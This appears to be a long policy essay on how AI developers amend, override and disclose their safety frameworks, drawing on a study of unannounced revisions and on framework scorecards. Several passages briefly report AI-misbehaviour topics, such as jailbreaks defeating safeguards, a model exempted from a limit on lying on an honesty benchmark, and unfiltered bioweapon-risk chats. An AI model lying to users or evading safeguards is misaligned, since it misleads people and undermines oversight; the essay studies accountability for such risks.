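A notice can help attackers. They can learn from Corvane's that its model will run for three weeks without a completed outside test. The notice should leave out the trick itself, but a company that decides alone what to withhold can also hide whatever embarrasses it, so a third party should check the redactions. In a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic's current policy requires any outside reviewers the company uses to say whether any redaction matters to their disagreements with the report. METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section* (2026) says that, for its review of the section on automated research in the February report, METR saw five passages that the public version omits.

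The August report shows why this check should be routine. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an incident that Anthropic redacted in full. Anthropic had asked its own model, Mythos 5, to review the draft. Mythos 5 wrote that the incident was among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned, and that the company could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. But a company's own product is not an independent reviewer, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside one.

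If revealing that a gap exists would be dangerous, the developer could give the full notice to the outside reviewer on the day of the decision and publish it once the gap has closed. The reviewer, rather than the developer, should decide when the gap has closed.

Publishing notices may also hurt honest companies, since a rival that doesn't look for failures has nothing to explain. The same August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The headline was still about the 133 million chats with the filters off. In a separate case, Anthropic disclosed three security incidents it had found in a review of 141,006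 test runs, and a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) in the US Congress then listed questions the company had failed to answer fully. According to The Next Web, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

Anthropic's candour earned it some credit with Mowshowitz, who found parts of the August report alarming but came away moderately more positive about the company. He had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about all of them. Such readers are rare, so a developer can't count on them. If several developers agreed to publish notices in the same form, a single notice would look less like a confession, and readers would start to wonder why a company never published any.

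A rule that covered only deliberate overrides would not have applied to the filters, because a setting had switched them off by accident, along with the logging that might have revealed the problem. For accidents like this, the deadline should run from the day of discovery. Anthropic described the gap in its report of 14 August, about four months after the gap ended in April. Under a 30-day limit, it would probably have had to publish by the end of May.

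Boilerplate is the hardest of the three problems, since British companies wrote plenty of it under a rule that required them to give reasons. Fixed fields help because a blank is easy to see. Reuters would have had nothing to write under "evidence" or "end date". But a company can also fill in the fields with empty phrases, so the outside reviewer should be able to return a notice within, say, five working days if the reasons in it would fit any other release equally well. The override would count as unexplained until the company replaced the notice.

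Even good notices lose their value if a developer publishes too many. If Corvane published a third notice about Section 4.2 within a year, its customers would reasonably conclude that the company no longer intended to wait for outside tests. Corvane should then have to keep the promise or openly propose an amendment.

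## How should a framework be amended, and should its commitments expire?

A developer that amends its framework before a launch doesn't need to override it, so amendments can get around a definition, a registered test or an outside reviewer's veto. Developers also use amendments to fix rules that turn out to be wrong. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise it. Outsiders often can't tell whether a revision is meant to fix a rule or avoid it, as with a footnote that Anthropic changed in May 2025.

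### A footnote, eight days before a launch

At that time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The ASL-3 security standard called for strong protection of model weights against most attackers, including criminal groups and the company's own employees. The only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee secretly working for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, whether or not they were working for a government.

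The footnote defines "sophisticated" by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic didn't say how many employees that was. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes this as a precaution, which the policy allowed even if the company wasn't sure the model needed the higher standard.

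Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. It thought amateurs seeking help with a weapon were more likely to get it through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards, than from a stolen model. It also thought that few employees were capable of theft, and that the main danger from models that automate research was sabotage by the models themselves. The argument about amateurs is reasonable, but the one about automated research is weaker, because a less careful rival could do a lot with a stolen model that works like a junior researcher. Outside hackers also often get in through an employee's account, so a company can't easily stop them if it discounts the threat from the employees with the most access.

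There is no public evidence that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. Its staff may have noticed, while preparing for the launch, that the wording required more than they had intended. But the company didn't explain the timing, and no outsider could check.

Anthropic also did most of what reformers ask for. It published a redline, stated its reasons and noted the change on its website, calling version 2.2 "a minor revision". Its policy required it to publish the new text "before any changes take effect", but it is unclear from the dates whether it did so before 14 May or on that day. A developer can be open about an amendment and still lower a standard in the week before the standard first applies.

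### Notice, reasons, a list and a redline

Proposals for better amendment rules tend to run four duties together, and each does a different job.

Notice gives people time to object before a change takes effect. METR asked for something similar in 2023, when it said that developers shouldn't change their policies in a rushed way. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outsider's comparison of the first two versions, dates Anthropic's promise to publish "before any changes take effect" to October 2024, but the promise set no minimum notice period. By July 2026, the clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) only required publication "prior to or on its effective date", which let the company publish a change on the day it took effect, without advance notice.

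A stated reason lets readers judge whether a change makes sense. The Seoul commitments and the laws in California and the EU all call for reasons in some form. But a developer can explain at length why it revised its framework without saying which commitments changed.

A complete list would fill that gap. Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", under which a developer would list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, so that readers could check each entry against the text. For version 2.2, an entry might have read:

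> **Change 1 weakens a commitment.** In the ASL-3 security standard's footnote on insiders, we previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. We now exclude any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process model weights, and any insider compromised by a state. Claude Opus 4 is the first model affected. We made this change because we think misuse is more likely to come from jailbreaks than from theft.

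Few readers would call that minor. The "first model affected" field, an addition to Zhu's proposal, would have made the timing clear.

Publishing a redline is the easiest duty to meet, because software can produce one in seconds, but it leaves the reader with the most work. Anthropic's redline for version 3.1 contains 15 marked blocks. Zhu found that six were editorial and that the other nine made up five material changes. For two of those five, Anthropic published no statement of whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. A redline of a complete rewrite, such as version 3.0, would be even harder to use, because nearly every line would be marked. Anthropic didn't publish a redline for that version, although it has for five of its eight revisions.

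Even a careful reader can miss a change if the developer publishes several accounts of it. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The policy's changelog includes this change and the reason for it. The summary on Anthropic's website lists only the new thresholds and a new promise to re-examine all thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article about the dropped promise, appeared when Claude Opus 4 came out. Its author later added a clarification that the website linked to a redline document in which Anthropic discussed the change.

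### What a reader of the announcement misses

Zhu's September 2026 study, *Silent Revision*, is the only systematic measurement of this problem. Zhu collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Seven developers had revised their frameworks, 19 times in total. Zhu traced 12 of those revisions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 rows of data.

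A change counts as material if it alters any of six things: the scope of a commitment, the threshold or trigger, the person or body responsible, the strength of the obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence of a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

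Let M be the number of material changes in a revision. Let S be the number that the account doesn't identify at all, and P the number that it mentions only in general terms, for instance by saying that safeguards have become "less prescriptive" without saying which. Then

strict rate = (S + P) / M,

lenient rate = S / M.

Eight of the traced revisions came with a published account. Together they made 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both, is 64% (252/392), and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30% (118/392). xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

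On the strict reading, the share of material changes left unidentified ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's, which had six changelog items for 21 material changes. Longer accounts didn't clearly help. For version 3.0, Anthropic published 14,274 words, including the announcement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified. Accounts with more separate items did somewhat better. The rate was 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for prose, but with only eight revisions that difference could easily be chance.

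Zhu also recorded the direction of each change. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure overstates the weakening because it leaves out 173 entirely new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48%. Developers are replacing old commitments more than they are simply dropping them, although a promise to publish a report may be a poor substitute for a promise to stop.

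On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings were silent. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore seem to mention weakenings about as often as strengthenings but describe them more vaguely. For example, when Google DeepMind deleted the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI research, it said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Some weakenings went unmentioned. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. The second framework left outside testing to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions the change.

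The study's main weakness is that Zhu was the only human who coded the data. Claude models did the first pass and all the repeat coding used to check it, and Zhu, who had written the rules and held the hypothesis, settled the disputes. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 changes, they agreed closely with the final codes on which changes were material. Agreement on whether the developer had announced a change, partly announced it or left it out was only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

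A second look at the disputed rows moved many changes from "silent" to "partly announced", which cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. I therefore put more weight on the strict rate, though it drops to 49% if each section of a framework counts once, however many commitments changed in it.

A low silent rate also doesn't mean a revision is good. Any revision with a redline has a silent rate of zero under Zhu's measure, so version 2.2 has a perfect score.

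### What the law requires

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has been in force since January 2026. According to Zhu, it requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material modification".

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires developers that have signed it to write a changelog for every framework update, describing how and why the framework changed. They must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the updated framework within five business days of confirming it.

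| Rule | Deadline | Recipient | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 30 days after a material modification | The public | New text and a justification |
| EU code | Five business days after the developer confirms an update | The AI Office | New text and a changelog of how and why it changed |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Before the change takes effect | The public | New text and its differences from the old one |
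| Anthropic, version 3.4 | By the day the change takes effect | The public | New text and its differences from the old one |

Both legal deadlines come after the change. If both rules had applied to version 2.2 and Anthropic had confirmed it on 14 May, the Californian deadline would have been 13 June, 22 days after Claude Opus 4 went on sale. The European deadline would have been 21 May, the day before the launch, and Anthropic would have had to notify only the AI Office.

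The EU code has one provision that looks more like advance notice. A developer must confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. If this deadline also applied to updates, version 2.2 would have been six days late. But the provision is about creating a framework, and the code elsewhere lets developers update theirs "as appropriate", so a developer could plausibly argue that it may confirm a framework in time and amend it the following week.

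A developer can also choose which document the law applies to. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. If the law covers only that document, Anthropic has no statutory duty to justify changes to its main policy. In the compliance framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. But by the time Zhu looked, Anthropic had removed the framework's three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so readers could see what the company said it had changed but couldn't compare the texts.

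The legal duties haven't visibly improved matters. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions by different companies aren't enough to show the law's effect, and the law may not cover some of the later ones. Still, a duty to give reasons was unlikely to produce a list of changes. The AI Office could get a list most easily, since it already receives each update and could ask the developer for one or make it itself.

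In the meantime, the Midas Project does much of the checking. Its Watchtower is an online log of edits to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent violations. Gallagher sorts the companies in its recent findings into those that evade their rules, those that ignore them and those that change them. The log has no agreed definition of a material change and doesn't estimate how much goes unannounced, so it can't replace a study like Zhu's. But it is faster, and it can catch edits that a developer makes without issuing a new version.

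Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But by late March 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text that defined its scope more narrowly. The original covered models that match the most capable existing ones, while the replacement covered only models that exceed them. Two people with different copies of "version 1.1" could therefore have disagreed about whether it applied to a given model. A rule that every published edit gets a new version number, and that every old version stays online, would take a developer almost no effort to follow.

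### Should weakening be harder than strengthening?

Under an asymmetric rule, a developer could tighten a commitment at once but would have to give notice, say 30 days, before weakening one. A developer that tightens a commitment by mistake will usually lose money and time but can reverse the change, whereas a mistaken loosening may give a dangerous model to people who can't be made to return it. The developer also has commercial reasons to loosen its rules before a launch, and these may weaken during the notice period.

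No researcher or watchdog group appears to have published a full version of this rule, or of a ban on weakening commitments shortly before a launch. Gallagher comes close, listing the lack of any "barrier to weakening commitments" among three gaps in current law, but doesn't say what the barrier should be. The closest wording in an actual framework is Anthropic's statement that it will "strive to avoid" making its safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This wording is soft, but it treats weakening differently from strengthening.

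The practical difficulty is deciding whether a change strengthens or weakens a commitment. In Zhu's data, 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments, or about 18%, did both. For example, Meta's old framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The April 2026 revision allows release if Meta has strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate. This relaxes the consequence of reaching the threshold but raises the standard of evidence. Zhu codes such mixed changes as weakenings, and an asymmetric rule should do the same, because a developer judging its own changes would usually find something it had strengthened.

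The rule also has to apply to each commitment separately, because a developer could describe almost any mixed package of changes as an improvement overall. In version 3.0 of its policy, for example, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26.

A ban on weakening a framework before a launch is impractical now that launches are so frequent. If a developer released a major model every six weeks and couldn't weaken anything in the 30 days before each release, it would have only 12 days in every 42 to loosen a bad rule. Anthropic has been revising its policy about that often. Its four revisions after version 3.0 came at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days.

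The delay works better if it is tied to models instead of the calendar. A weakened commitment would apply only to models whose testing begins after the notice period ends. The developer could still amend its framework at any time, but it couldn't weaken a commitment for a model it was about to release. Under this rule, Claude Opus 4 would have remained under the old security standard. If Anthropic couldn't meet that standard in time, its policy already let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, provided they shared the plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

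Developers will object that they sometimes need to loosen a rule quickly. A temporary exception lets them do this without amending the rule. Suppose a company has promised to publish all its test results within 30 days, and one result describes a working attack on hospital computers. Publishing it would be reckless, and a 30-day notice period for changing the rule would end too late. An outside reviewer can approve an exception for that one result in days, and the exception ends when the hospitals have fixed the flaw. If the same problem keeps coming up, the company can amend the rule with notice. Tightening a rule needs no notice, so the company can also respond to a new danger without delay.

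The remaining drawback of a 30-day notice period is that a bad rule stays in force for another month, which usually does little harm. When Anthropic lengthened its three-month testing interval in 2024, such a notice period would have meant at most one more rushed round of testing. A developer may also hesitate to adopt a strict rule if it knows that relaxing it later will be slow and conspicuous. One answer is to adopt the rule for a trial period with a fixed review date, but then it matters a great deal what happens if nobody carries out the review.

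### When a deadline passes and nobody has acted

The default outcome if nobody acts by a sunset review's deadline affects safety more than the deadline itself, though supporters of these reviews sometimes treat the date as the important part.

Zhu counted 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Suppose each one lapsed after a year unless the board renewed it, and the board failed to renew one in ten each year, through disagreement or oversight. About seven would lapse in the first year. After five years, 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% would remain, and the company would have lost about 28 commitments without ever deciding to weaken its policy. If the 69 items were exceptions to rules instead, the same failure rate would restore about 28 of the original rules.

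American legislation has an example of each kind. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban ended in September 2004 because Congress did not renew it, so its opponents never had to win a vote to repeal it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the government new surveillance powers and set 16 of the provisions to expire at the end of 2005. These provisions were closer to exceptions, since they relaxed earlier limits on the government. Congress extended them briefly and then, in 2006, made 14 permanent. It kept renewing the rest until they lapsed in March 2020.

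These two cases suggest that an expiry date is a weaker check on an exception than it appears, because those who benefit from the exception will argue for renewal. A protective rule, such as a commitment in a safety framework, is more likely to lapse, because the members of the public it protects are spread out and may not know that the deadline is coming. Two cases don't show how sunset clauses work in general, however, and Congress is under quite different pressures from a company's board.

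A commitment should stay in force until the developer replaces it, even if the review is late. An exception should end on its expiry date. If the developer hasn't confirmed by the review date that a test still works, the threshold should count as crossed, as it should when a test is known to be outdated. In all three cases, the more cautious result applies if the developer does nothing.

The drawback of this default is that a bad rule can survive for years because nobody bothers to remove it. But the developer has a reason to remove a pointless rule, since it bears most of the burden, and it can do so whenever it is willing to say so publicly. I think keeping some bad rules is a much smaller danger than gradually losing good ones.

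### Reviews that do more than renew

The EU code already requires a developer to assess its framework at least every twelve months after it puts a model on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or isn't being followed. One such reason is a serious incident, at the developer or involving a similar model elsewhere, that suggests unacceptable risk. The developer must consider whether the framework suits the models it expects to have over the next twelve months, record any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them, and plan how to avoid more. METR (2025) includes the same steps in its example framework, which has separate parts for what triggers an assessment, what the assessment contains and how to log changes.

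The code has the right default for commitments because they don't lapse if the assessment is late. But the provision doesn't require the developer to publish the assessment, and a year is a long time in this field. A legal minimum can also become the normal practice. In its first framework, Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026, the company changed this to at least every twelve months and described the edit as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The changelog didn't mention that the new interval was twice as long.

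The code could go out of date in the same way. When the European Commission published the final text, a statement in *AI Act Documents* asked it to present a mechanism for regularly updating the safety chapter.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Williams and Freund describe these goals as things the company intends to achieve over the coming months and years. Anthropic calls them "ambitious but achievable" and "not hard commitments". It promises to report whether it has met each goal, set new goals when it meets existing ones, and keep old versions of the Roadmap online. Its Risk Reports must also cover any changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed.

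A goal on this list ends when Anthropic meets it or publicly fails to, so renewal is never automatic. In April 2026, the company announced that it had met two goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. This is sensible practice, but both goals were easy to declare complete because they only required Anthropic to launch projects and write a report. Neither measured whether its models had become safer. And since the goals aren't commitments, the company only has to say so if it misses one.

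The greatest risk with any scheduled review is that it becomes a formality. If a board had to re-examine 69 commitments at one meeting, it would probably renew them all in a single vote. Many US states passed laws in the late 1970s that set expiry dates for their government agencies, and some states later dropped or suspended those laws, partly because the reviews took so much time. A developer could instead review about six commitments a month, starting with thresholds and tests, which go out of date fastest. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a narrower rule that required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. The current version has no such rule, though the company must still describe its safeguards in its Risk Reports.

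Each review should also have to include information that the reviewers can't supply from memory. For a threshold, that might be the latest model's score, the date the developer expects a model to cross the threshold, and any case in the past year where the rule changed what the company did. A rule that has never changed anything may be useless, or it may be guarding against a danger that hasn't arrived yet. The reviewer should have to say which, and the developer should publish the answer before deciding whether to keep the rule.

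## Which developers have adopted any of these provisions?

No developer has adopted all six provisions. Six of the seven that have revised their frameworks published some account of the latest changes. Microsoft has promised a review at least every twelve months. But no developer is known to need an outside reviewer's approval before making an exception, and several have removed figures that helped outsiders check their thresholds.

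### The frameworks in force

Twelve developers have published frameworks, the same twelve as at the end of 2025. When Zhu collected the frameworks in September 2026, five of the developers had never issued a second version. Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA were still using frameworks from February 2025, and Magic, which builds coding models, was using one from July 2024.

No new developer had joined them. In July the Future of Life Institute urged Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish a full framework.

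Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy as current on 2 December. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August but doesn't appear to have published the new text. The other developers may have revised theirs since September.

In the table, "at most in part" means the evidence rules out full adoption but not a weaker version. A dash means the answer is undetermined, not "no". The notice column mostly reflects what each developer published with its latest revision, which may be more than its framework requires.

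| Developer and version | Defined terms | Tests fixed in advance | External sign-off | Reasons for overrides | Notice of amendments | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | In part: defines "double the rate of progress" but not "strong argument" | No: "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" | In part: "explicit approval" by board and trust for one kind of argument | In part: will "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations" | Yes, but without advance warning: "will record the differences" | In part: safety goals have target dates, the policy has none |
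| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | In part: a figure for "severe", none for "sufficiently minimize" | At most in part | No: leadership makes "all final decisions" | In part: public acknowledgement if it lowers safeguards after a rival's release | In part: twelve-item change log | – |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | At most in part: dropped "2x" in version 3.0 | At most in part | Apparently no: version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function" | – | In part: six-item list | – |
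| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | At most in part: "strong additional evidence" | At most in part | – | – | In part: seven-item change log | – |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | – | – | – | – | In part: six-item change log | Yes: "At least every twelve months" |
| Naver, 2.0 (July 2026) | – | At most in part: dropped a numerical trigger | – | – | In part: prose summary | – |
| xAI (June 2026) | – | At most in part: a test score gave way to "a margin of security" | – | – | No: no account of any revision | – |
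| Magic, 1.0 (July 2024) | At most in part | In part: a trigger at 50% on a coding benchmark | – | – | No second version | – |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42 and NVIDIA (all February 2025) | At most in part | – | – | – | No second version | – |

The marks for tests at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are based on the Future of Life Institute's July report, which recommended that all three make their thresholds measurable. The marks for terms at the five developers that have never revised their frameworks are based on scores from Stelling and colleagues, who gave every developer less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept.

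### Clearer dangers, vaguer safeguards

Anthropic defines dangers more precisely than the safeguards it would want against them. One of its thresholds concerns models that could replace its researchers "at competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Another concerns help with new biological or chemical weapons, and a footnote specifies harm comparable to or worse than COVID-19. An outsider could at least argue about whether a model had reached these thresholds.

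For safeguards, Anthropic mostly recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. The company admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they do, Anthropic judges its own arguments, with some outside review.

Anthropic comes close to fixing a test in advance, but for a safety goal rather than a danger threshold. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and promised to judge the result in a report comparing the two sets of findings. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, using bounties it had run between April and September.

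Outsiders knew the comparison and the deadline months before the result. They didn't know exactly how Anthropic would weigh the findings, because the standard was only that Anthropic's own findings should be "more substantial in aggregate". The goal also mentioned chemical weapons, while the bounties in the comparison concerned biological ones. A stricter version would have set the scoring rule in advance and named an outside judge, but a danger threshold could take much the same form as this goal.

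Anthropic's duty to report departures from the safeguards in its Risk Reports resembles "comply or explain", but it doesn't cover every requirement of the policy, and Anthropic decides which departures are noteworthy. OpenAI's duty to explain is narrower because it applies when the company lowers its safeguards in response to a rival.

Developers' commitments to scheduled review are hard to compare, because a promise to revise a framework may not include a date, and developers that have signed the EU code must assess their frameworks every year anyway. One Anthropic commitment has a kind of expiry condition. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second condition allows the delay to end even if the model is no safer.

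### The figures that developers removed

The most worrying pattern, which Zhu found, is that developers repeatedly dropped numerical standards when they revised commitments about triggers and thresholds.

xAI is the clearest case. Its December 2025 framework still limited the share of lies a model could tell on the MASK honesty benchmark to less than half, the limit it had excused its coding model from meeting. In June 2026 xAI replaced this with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include a margin of security. Outsiders can't check an unspecified margin as they could the old limit. xAI also published no account of the revision, so its reasons are unknown.

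Naver, the South Korean internet company, previously aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Its July 2026 framework instead provides for an impact assessment before launch and evaluations afterwards. Naver said it was replacing a single performance criterion with separate criteria for context, use and impact. That may be a sensible change for a company whose risks depend on how people use its products, but it removes a schedule that outsiders could have checked.

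Magic has kept its trigger at 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Within weeks of publishing its policy, though, the company replaced the scores of other models that it had cited to justify the trigger, presumably because newer models had made the comparison out of date. It did not change the policy's version number. The trigger is now more than two years old.

Anthropic made one of its commitments easier to check even though it removed a numerical threshold. Until February 2026, it had to reassess a model comprehensively once the model's effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of further training had accumulated. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Outsiders can see whether a report is on time, whereas only the company could measure effective compute. However, a model might improve a great deal between reports, although Anthropic also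 promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one.

Adding a figure does not always strengthen a commitment. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. The new rule is clear, but it lets fewer people compare the public version with the original. Anthropic explained, reasonably, that some of the evidence was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

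The latest revisions at Google DeepMind and Meta were more encouraging. By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments, weakened or removed six and added eleven. Meta strengthened thirteen, weakened or removed eleven and added 57, more than the 49 commitments in its previous framework. These counts weight every change equally, so Meta's decision to allow the release of some models it would previously have withheld is counted as just one of the eleven commitments weakened or removed.

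### Commitments in a second document

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a separate document for legal compliance, so a reader of the main framework may miss a provision or find a different version of it. For example, Anthropic's main policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. The company uses a compliance framework to address laws that define the term with specific figures, such as California's, so the sharper definition applies there.

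Anthropic's provisions on security audits have also moved to its compliance framework. Version 2.2 of its main policy called for plans expected to include independent checks of its risk assessments, audits of a sample of its security controls and tests by "industry-renowned" experts. Anthropic dropped this passage in version 3.0. The closest text Zhu found is in the compliance framework, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". That wording covers some of the same measures in much less detail. Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 did not connect the two documents.

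Keeping two documents also means updating both. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in the main policy. The corresponding revision of the compliance framework appears to be the one dated 8 June, 67 days later. When Anthropic changed the threshold again in July, it updated the framework within 16 days. The delay matters if a model is near the threshold and would cross it under one document but not the other. Outsiders can't tell whether the two documents differed in this way in the spring, because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier versions of the framework.

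OpenAI's compliance document, dated May 2026, applies the relevant parts of the company's Preparedness Framework. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach and noted that it includes practices beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI can therefore promise more than the law requires, but the extra promises may remain in the document that regulators have less power over. A simple remedy would be for each developer to publish a table showing which document contains each commitment and which text prevails if they conflict.

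### SaferAI's scores and the 54% ceiling

Stelling and colleagues provide the most detailed assessment of the frameworks. In December 2025 they scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, drawn partly from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. For each of the 780 combinations of developer and criterion, they published a score, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can point to the exact judgment it disputes.

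Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers thought low scores might be natural in such a young field.

They also calculated that a developer would score 54% if it adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion, three times the median and 20 percentage points more than Anthropic. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, but Anthropic earned 75%, so the hypothetical developer also gets 75%.

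Each of the practices behind the 54% has already been published by at least one company, which is good evidence that developers could tighten their frameworks. A developer can still argue that a practice suits a rival better, or that it couldn't adopt all of them at once, but it would have a harder time arguing that nobody could write such a commitment yet.

The ceiling varies a great deal by subject:

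| Subject | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing decisions | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Developers can copy examples of governance, such as who decides, who audits and what the board oversees, from one another and from older industries. In risk analysis, which includes setting a limit on risk and turning it into measurable thresholds, even the combined best practice is weak. A developer could therefore name a decision-maker or commission an audit fairly soon, but defining its thresholds as tests would take new research.

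The median score for governance is about as low as for other areas, and seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit. If lack of knowledge were the main obstacle, developers should have made the most progress on governance. Reluctance to give up control is probably part of the reason for the low scores, although a small company may also lack the staff for separate audit and risk teams.

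The 54% doesn't show that a framework with all these practices would work. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may not follow a practice it has published. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have also replaced the texts that SaferAI scored, so half the scores, including the highest, no longer describe a framework in force. Some of the practices counted in the 54% may have been dropped with the old texts, though Anthropic still has its Responsible Scaling Officer. The lowest score, Cohere's, still applied in September 2026.

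Zhu suggests that anyone who scores a framework should state the version and score it again after each revision. That would have meant scoring Anthropic's policy five times between February and July 2026. Rescoring only the criteria that a revision affects would take less work, and a complete list of changes would also help scorers identify those criteria.

### The Summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is more recent but less detailed. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. That area's four indicators have almost the same names as SaferAI's four subjects. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven experts in AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade for each area, choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged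 the grades.

For safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute reviewers gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. They gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The lower grades are hard to read as judgments on wording. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, and the institute says their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. It says the same of DeepSeek, which still got a lower grade. xAI has a framework but scored only one step above two companies without one. The reviewers found no procedure linking xAI's thresholds to release decisions, so they considered the thresholds effectively non-binding.

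The reviewers recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and reverse its retreat from its commitment to pause. They wanted OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the internal Safety Advisory Group. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. One likely reason is a revision, recorded by Zhu, that replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". The reviewers also thought Meta needed a way to audit its framework.

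These requests overlap heavily with the six provisions, but the panel may share some of the reformers' assumptions. One member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel in February publicly disputed OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much each reviewer influenced the average. OpenAI still came second, which makes a strong bias against it less likely.

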